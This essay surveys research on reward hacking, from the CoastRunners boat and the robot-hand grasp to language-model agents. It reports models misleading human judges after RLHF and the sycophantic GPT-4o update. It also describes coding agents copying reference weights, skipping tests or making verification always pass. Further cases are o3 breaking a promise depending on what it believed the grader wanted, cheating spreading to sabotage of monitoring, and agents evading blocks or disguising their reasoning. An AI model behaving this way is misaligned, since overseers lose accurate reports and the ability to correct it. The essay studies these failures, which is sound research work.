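Both errors can occur in an invented version of the grasping task. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and a fake one 0, and raters who see the hand in front of the object think there is a 70 percent chance that it is holding the object. They then value both at 7, overestimating the fake by 7 and underestimating the real grasp by 3, so training doesn't favor the real one. Now suppose the robot can also grasp the object and wave it at the camera, which removes all doubt but wastes time worth 1 point. Raters correctly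 value this at 9, so training favors it over a plain grasp, which is worth 10 but which they value at 7, even though the waving only serves to prove that the grasp is real.

The 2017 post described deceptive inflation without using the term, but its hand example did not show overjustification. Lang and colleagues also considered changing the training algorithm to account for what raters can and cannot see. Sometimes this recovers the true values. In other realistic cases, even unlimited feedback is consistent with several sets of values, and choosing the wrong set can lead to very poor results.

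### Do language models learn to fool people?

The best-known test for this effect in language models, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used human judges and two tasks with known correct answers. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had the passage and three minutes to evaluate the answer. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could write and run their own tests.

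The judges took no part in the training. For question answering, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but judges approved of their work more often. The last two columns of the table give the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct.

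| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues classed the CoastRunners boat's behavior, by contrast, as unintended but not misleading.

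Later work has cast serious doubt on the question-answering result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the passage. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not check it, training could teach the policy little except how to sound right.

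They retested only the setup with the general reward model, one of the original three. With the original code, the reward rose and accuracy did not, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

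The critique attributes all the reward hacking in this setup to the missing text. But cutting the passages again while keeping the other changes did not bring the hacking back, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The older model or the prompts must therefore have contributed. The critique does not repeat the human study, or retest the task-specific reward model or the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. It accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubts only how strongly ordinary RLHF brings it out.

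Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators work under similar limits. But their paper doesn't mention this, and their own judges could consult the passage. The question-answering experiments are best read as a language version of the hand, in which a judge who lacks the necessary information rewards a convincing fake, and they are weak evidence about training with a judge who can see the text. The programming result is better supported for now, but it comes from ten judges and one small model.

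If the effect is real, it goes beyond the 2017 case, in which the robot hand fooled the people whose judgements had trained it. These models learned to satisfy an automatic substitute for human judgement, and what they learned also fooled people whose judgements had not been used to train them.

### The flattering update

A much larger example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment,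 and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before launch, the update generally scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

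The trial with users measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had just begun to reward, so a model trained to collect approval was likely to pass. As with the boat, people who looked at the behaviour itself noticed a problem that the score did not reflect.

GPT-4o's sycophancy is closer to rater error than to designer error, because users approved of answers that many of them might have rejected on reflection. But they could read everything in those answers, and some probably wanted the flattery. The harm came later, when people acted on the advice or came to depend on it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI had also chosen how much weight to give each signal, so the mistake was partly the designer's,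 as it was with the boat.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had already described the general problem under Goodhart's law and proposed combining several rewards as one defence. OpenAI was doing this, and said it worked until the update changed the balance between the rewards. The example of the hand is less useful here, because a better camera angle could expose a fake grasp, but a user rating a single answer cannot yet know how the advice will turn out.

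## 2025 and 2026: what the early cases say about language-model agents

Language models now also work as agents that write and run software, search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of this work doesn't need a human rater, because a program can check whether code passes its tests or a calculation is correct. Developers then use RL to train the model on the score from this program, or from another model, which researchers call the grader. Automatic grading avoids the errors of hurried or flattered raters, but the agent, like the CoastRunners boat, is trained on a fixed score that it may be able to earn without doing the task.

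A task from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how this can happen. The agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, while keeping the resulting model essentially the same. The grader times the script and compares the final weights, the numbers that make up the model, with a reference set. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* points out that the agent can copy the reference weights and skip the training. METR reported hacking in almost 100 percent of runs. METR uses the task to test agents, but a training task with the same flaw would reward the copying.

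Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts a hard programming task 100 times during training. It solves the task properly once and cheats successfully ten times, for instance by storing the answers the tests expect. The grader gives all eleven attempts full marks, so training mostly reinforces cheating. On an easier task with 60 proper solutions and the same ten cheats, training would mostly reinforce proper solutions.

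Some commercial coding agents also game their tests. To detect this, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, ran extra tests that the agents couldn't see, checked for edits to the test files, and had a language model judge the work. They found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

### The argument for continuity

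Jack Clark, who helped write up the boat experiment in 2016 and later moved to Anthropic, said in an October 2025 talk that the boat was no different from a language model trained on "some confusing reward function" that correlates with being helpful. He also said the boat was willing to keep setting itself on fire as long as it "obtained its goal, which was the high score". In the talk, he gave no evidence for either statement beyond the boat itself.

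*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that correct rewards become harder to specify as models produce more complex work and get better at finding loopholes. RL agents exploit faults in handwritten rewards. Human feedback removes the most obvious faults, but the robot hand and the overoptimised summaries show that it leaves others. The paper also discusses situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including what its supervisors check. A model with enough of it could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a fault only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalising the cheating that supervisors catch might then teach it to cheat more subtly.

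This last step was mostly a prediction in 2022. A revision in March 2025 added OpenAI's o1 model, which hacked its virtual environment to get hidden information it needed for a task. The revision also cited experiments by Wen and colleagues on misled judges. Later criticism has weakened half of those experiments.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also opens with the boat and the hand. It is a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rogero describes a progression from simple exploits, which early algorithms found more or less by accident, to deliberate cheating and then to cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers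 to their test.

The later cases are more elaborate than the boat's circles. But Rogero picked them because they are striking, so we can't tell from the sequence whether the same process produced them all.

### Reward as reinforcement

Clark's description of the boat assumes that its goal was to score points. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward reinforces the behaviour that led to it, but need not become the trained system's goal. By this argument, the boat's training does not establish that points were its goal.

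The boat's policy turned pixels into key presses. Training strengthened the presses that kept the boat in the lagoon, and the policy didn't need to represent a score for this to happen. If OpenAI had stopped training and set every target's value to zero, the boat would presumably have kept circling.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which the reward had no flaw. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent earned full reward in training, but it had learned to run to the right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward.

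Turner's argument leaves most of the worry about agents intact, because an agent can game its tests without pursuing reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as skipped and does so without ever reasoning about the grader. The argument does rule out attributing a desire for reward to the boat and then expecting the same desire in its successors. When the grader changes, a model with a fixed habit will behave as before, but a model that pursues the grader's approval will change its behaviour as soon as it believes that the grader rewards something else.

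### Does RL make a model follow its grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured that difference in OpenAI's o3. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and they measured it by changing that belief.

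They first had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages about an invented world. In one version, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other version, the two preferences are swapped. They then trained one copy of the model on each set of documents and gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The measure is

gap = R₁ − R₂,

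where R₁ is how often a copy uses the style when it believes that the grader wants it and users don't, and R₂ is how often a copy uses it when it believes the reverse. A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. The researchers needed the conflict because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. They trained on documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

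The method worked on three versions of an open model that the researchers had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version's largest gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. A model that others had trained to reward hack had an average gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

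For o3, the researchers used snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as RL went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

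| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late snapshot therefore broke its promise most often when it believed that its developer wanted honesty. Its rate of 87 percent was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not create this dishonesty. However, its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

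The result comes from one model's training run, mostly on coding tasks, and the upward trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Højmark and colleagues couldn't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. They also didn't test the publicly released version of o3, which had safety training.

Still, it is the best evidence so far on Turner's question. RL does not necessarily make reward a model's target, but in this run it moved the model in that direction. The CoastRunners experiment could not have shown this, because the agent steering the boat had no beliefs about its grader.

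### Does it help that the model understands?

A second objection to the comparison is that the early failures may have been limited to systems too narrow to have learned what people wanted. The agent steering the boat had no information about races except pixels and points. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want from software, and can explain why deleting a failing test doesn't fix a bug.

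Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, write that "one might have hoped" for this. They collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and conclude that large models' knowledge gives an optimiser better tools for exploiting rewards. Krakovna, who led the 2020 article on specification gaming, is a co-author. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* poses the same objection as a question and answers that a reward function has to be source code, and computers do "what the source code says, not what the programmer intended".

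That answer is right about the grader but doesn't address the objection, which is about the agent. An agent that knew what the programmer intended could in principle do what was intended, even though the code would also reward something else.

"AI Finds A Way" describes an agent that researchers trained to play the dungeon game NetHack, using rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress. The agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic mould on the first level, which made other monsters take on random appearances. The game's check for reaching a character called the Oracle accepted monsters that looked like the Oracle, so the agent appeared to reach the character in 40 percent of games, an unprecedented rate. Earlier, less capable agents had never found this trick.

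In Minecraft, an agent pretrained on videos of human play found a glitch that displayed an item in its inventory without the agent having made it, and the reward function counted the item. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games, in which players practise basic crafting, did not exploit the glitch. In these two agents, human knowledge helped with both finding and avoiding exploits. Neither agent could take written instructions, so these cases test the objection only indirectly.

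### The boat race, with language models

A more direct test uses the toy boat race that Leike and colleagues built in 2017. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted it to text and had language models choose the moves. The game gives 3 points for each arrow tile and, as *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) explains, deducts 1 point per step. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off one arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which is also 4 points in eight steps, so an agent that understood the race would lose no points by running it properly.

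Çağatan and Zhao's agents had 50 steps. The prompt gave them the grid and the available moves, but not the aim or the scoring. A hidden measure of net progress added one point for each clockwise move and subtracted one for each counterclockwise move. The first two rows of the table follow from the rules, and the rest are experimental averages.

| Agent | Points earned | Net progress |
|---|---|---|
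| Perfect laps | 25 | 50 |
| Stepping back and forth throughout | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) after RL on the points | about 22 | about 0 |

The best of the untrained agents worked out from the grid that it should go round the track, and did so almost perfectly, which supports the objection. Çağatan and Zhao present GPT-5-mini as the contrasting case because it began stepping back and forth, and in one episode continued even after remarking on the pattern in its reasoning. But it earned far fewer points than stepping back and forth would bring, so much of its trouble was probably poor navigation. Poor navigation was probably also much of the Instruct model's trouble, since telling it the goal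 raised its progress by 31 points but it still did much worse than the Thinking model, which was not told the goal.

The result in the final row resembles the original boat's behavior. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models that had done badly at everything, using reinforcement learning with the visible points as the reward. The models learned to earn nearly the maximum while making no net progress. The researchers explain that a model immediately finds the nearest source of points, and training entrenches that behavior before the model has tried a lap. In a related task, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome.

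These are small models by 2026 standards, and the 14B run stopped before training had fully converged. Nobody has yet applied the same training to a model that already ran perfect laps, which would directly test whether understanding protects against a faulty reward. Çağatan and Zhao say they have not yet demonstrated transfer to coding agents.

### Telling an agent not to cheat

If models understand what people want, a plain instruction should do much to stop them from gaming a task. METR tested this in June 2025 on a task that the model gamed in 80 percent of runs. Rogero reprints the results.

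| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5 percent, as they would be with 20 runs per prompt. If so, a 10-point difference is only two runs, too few to show that any wording made the behaviour more or less common. Still, no wording came close to stopping it.

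In other tasks, the wording of the prompt has more effect. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios, including a chess game, with prompts ranging from "Please win at all costs" to "Please don't cheat", and the models' behaviour varied strongly with the prompt. METR's result therefore shows that asking a model not to cheat isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that asking is generally useless.

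The models' written reasoning suggests that they often do not cheat out of ignorance. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model in training that planned to "circumvent verify to always return true", where "verify" was the function checking its work. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman reads many of these rationales as attempts to present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Some models may therefore know that they are cheating, while others may have convinced themselves of a different view of the task.

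### Cheating that spreads

The boat played only one game, so its reward hacking could not affect anything else. Language models do many kinds of work, so cheating learned on one task could affect others. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined this using coding tasks from the company's own training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual conversation, but not from more complex tasks.

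ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins had also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it, but that habit affected only its choice of words. Here, training on one kind of misbehaviour led to other kinds that no grader had rewarded. Readers of the 2016 and 2017 reports would have had no reason to expect this.

Anthropic reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, and the grader still rewards it, but the cheating now counts as following instructions. Højmark and colleagues attribute the benefit to a smaller gap between what the developer asks for and what training rewards.

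This is hard to reconcile with Clark's claim that there is no difference between the boat and a language model. A sentence of permission would have had no effect on the boat, but it changed what the language model learned from the same kind of training. The objection from understanding is therefore partly right. What the model understands may not stop it from cheating, but it affects what else the cheating leads to. Nobody knows quite why the method works. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later found that common remedies of this sort can hide the misconduct until a particular context brings it out.

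### Do abler models cheat more?

The studies that Rogero reviews conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often, as they should if the boat's circling was the start of a steady progression. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the same pattern, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, and *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable models cheat less. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent and very capable model, had the highest cheating rate that METR had recorded for any public model on its standard set-up.

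Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems, and judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. METR counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and found them in about 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on an early version of one set of tasks. Task difficulty also matters. Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions, as one would expect if training had rewarded cheating mainly where honest solutions were rare.

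How much an agent cheats also depends on what its developers do. Rogero reports general agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. Some cheating remains, because more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Developers can also have a second model read an agent's written reasoning and flag signs of cheating. But if they build that check into the training reward, the agent may learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

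Even a low cheating rate can be hard to interpret, because some models recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader's preferred coding style conflicted with the user's. The model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. A model that follows its grader would do the same if it believed the grader was checking for honesty.
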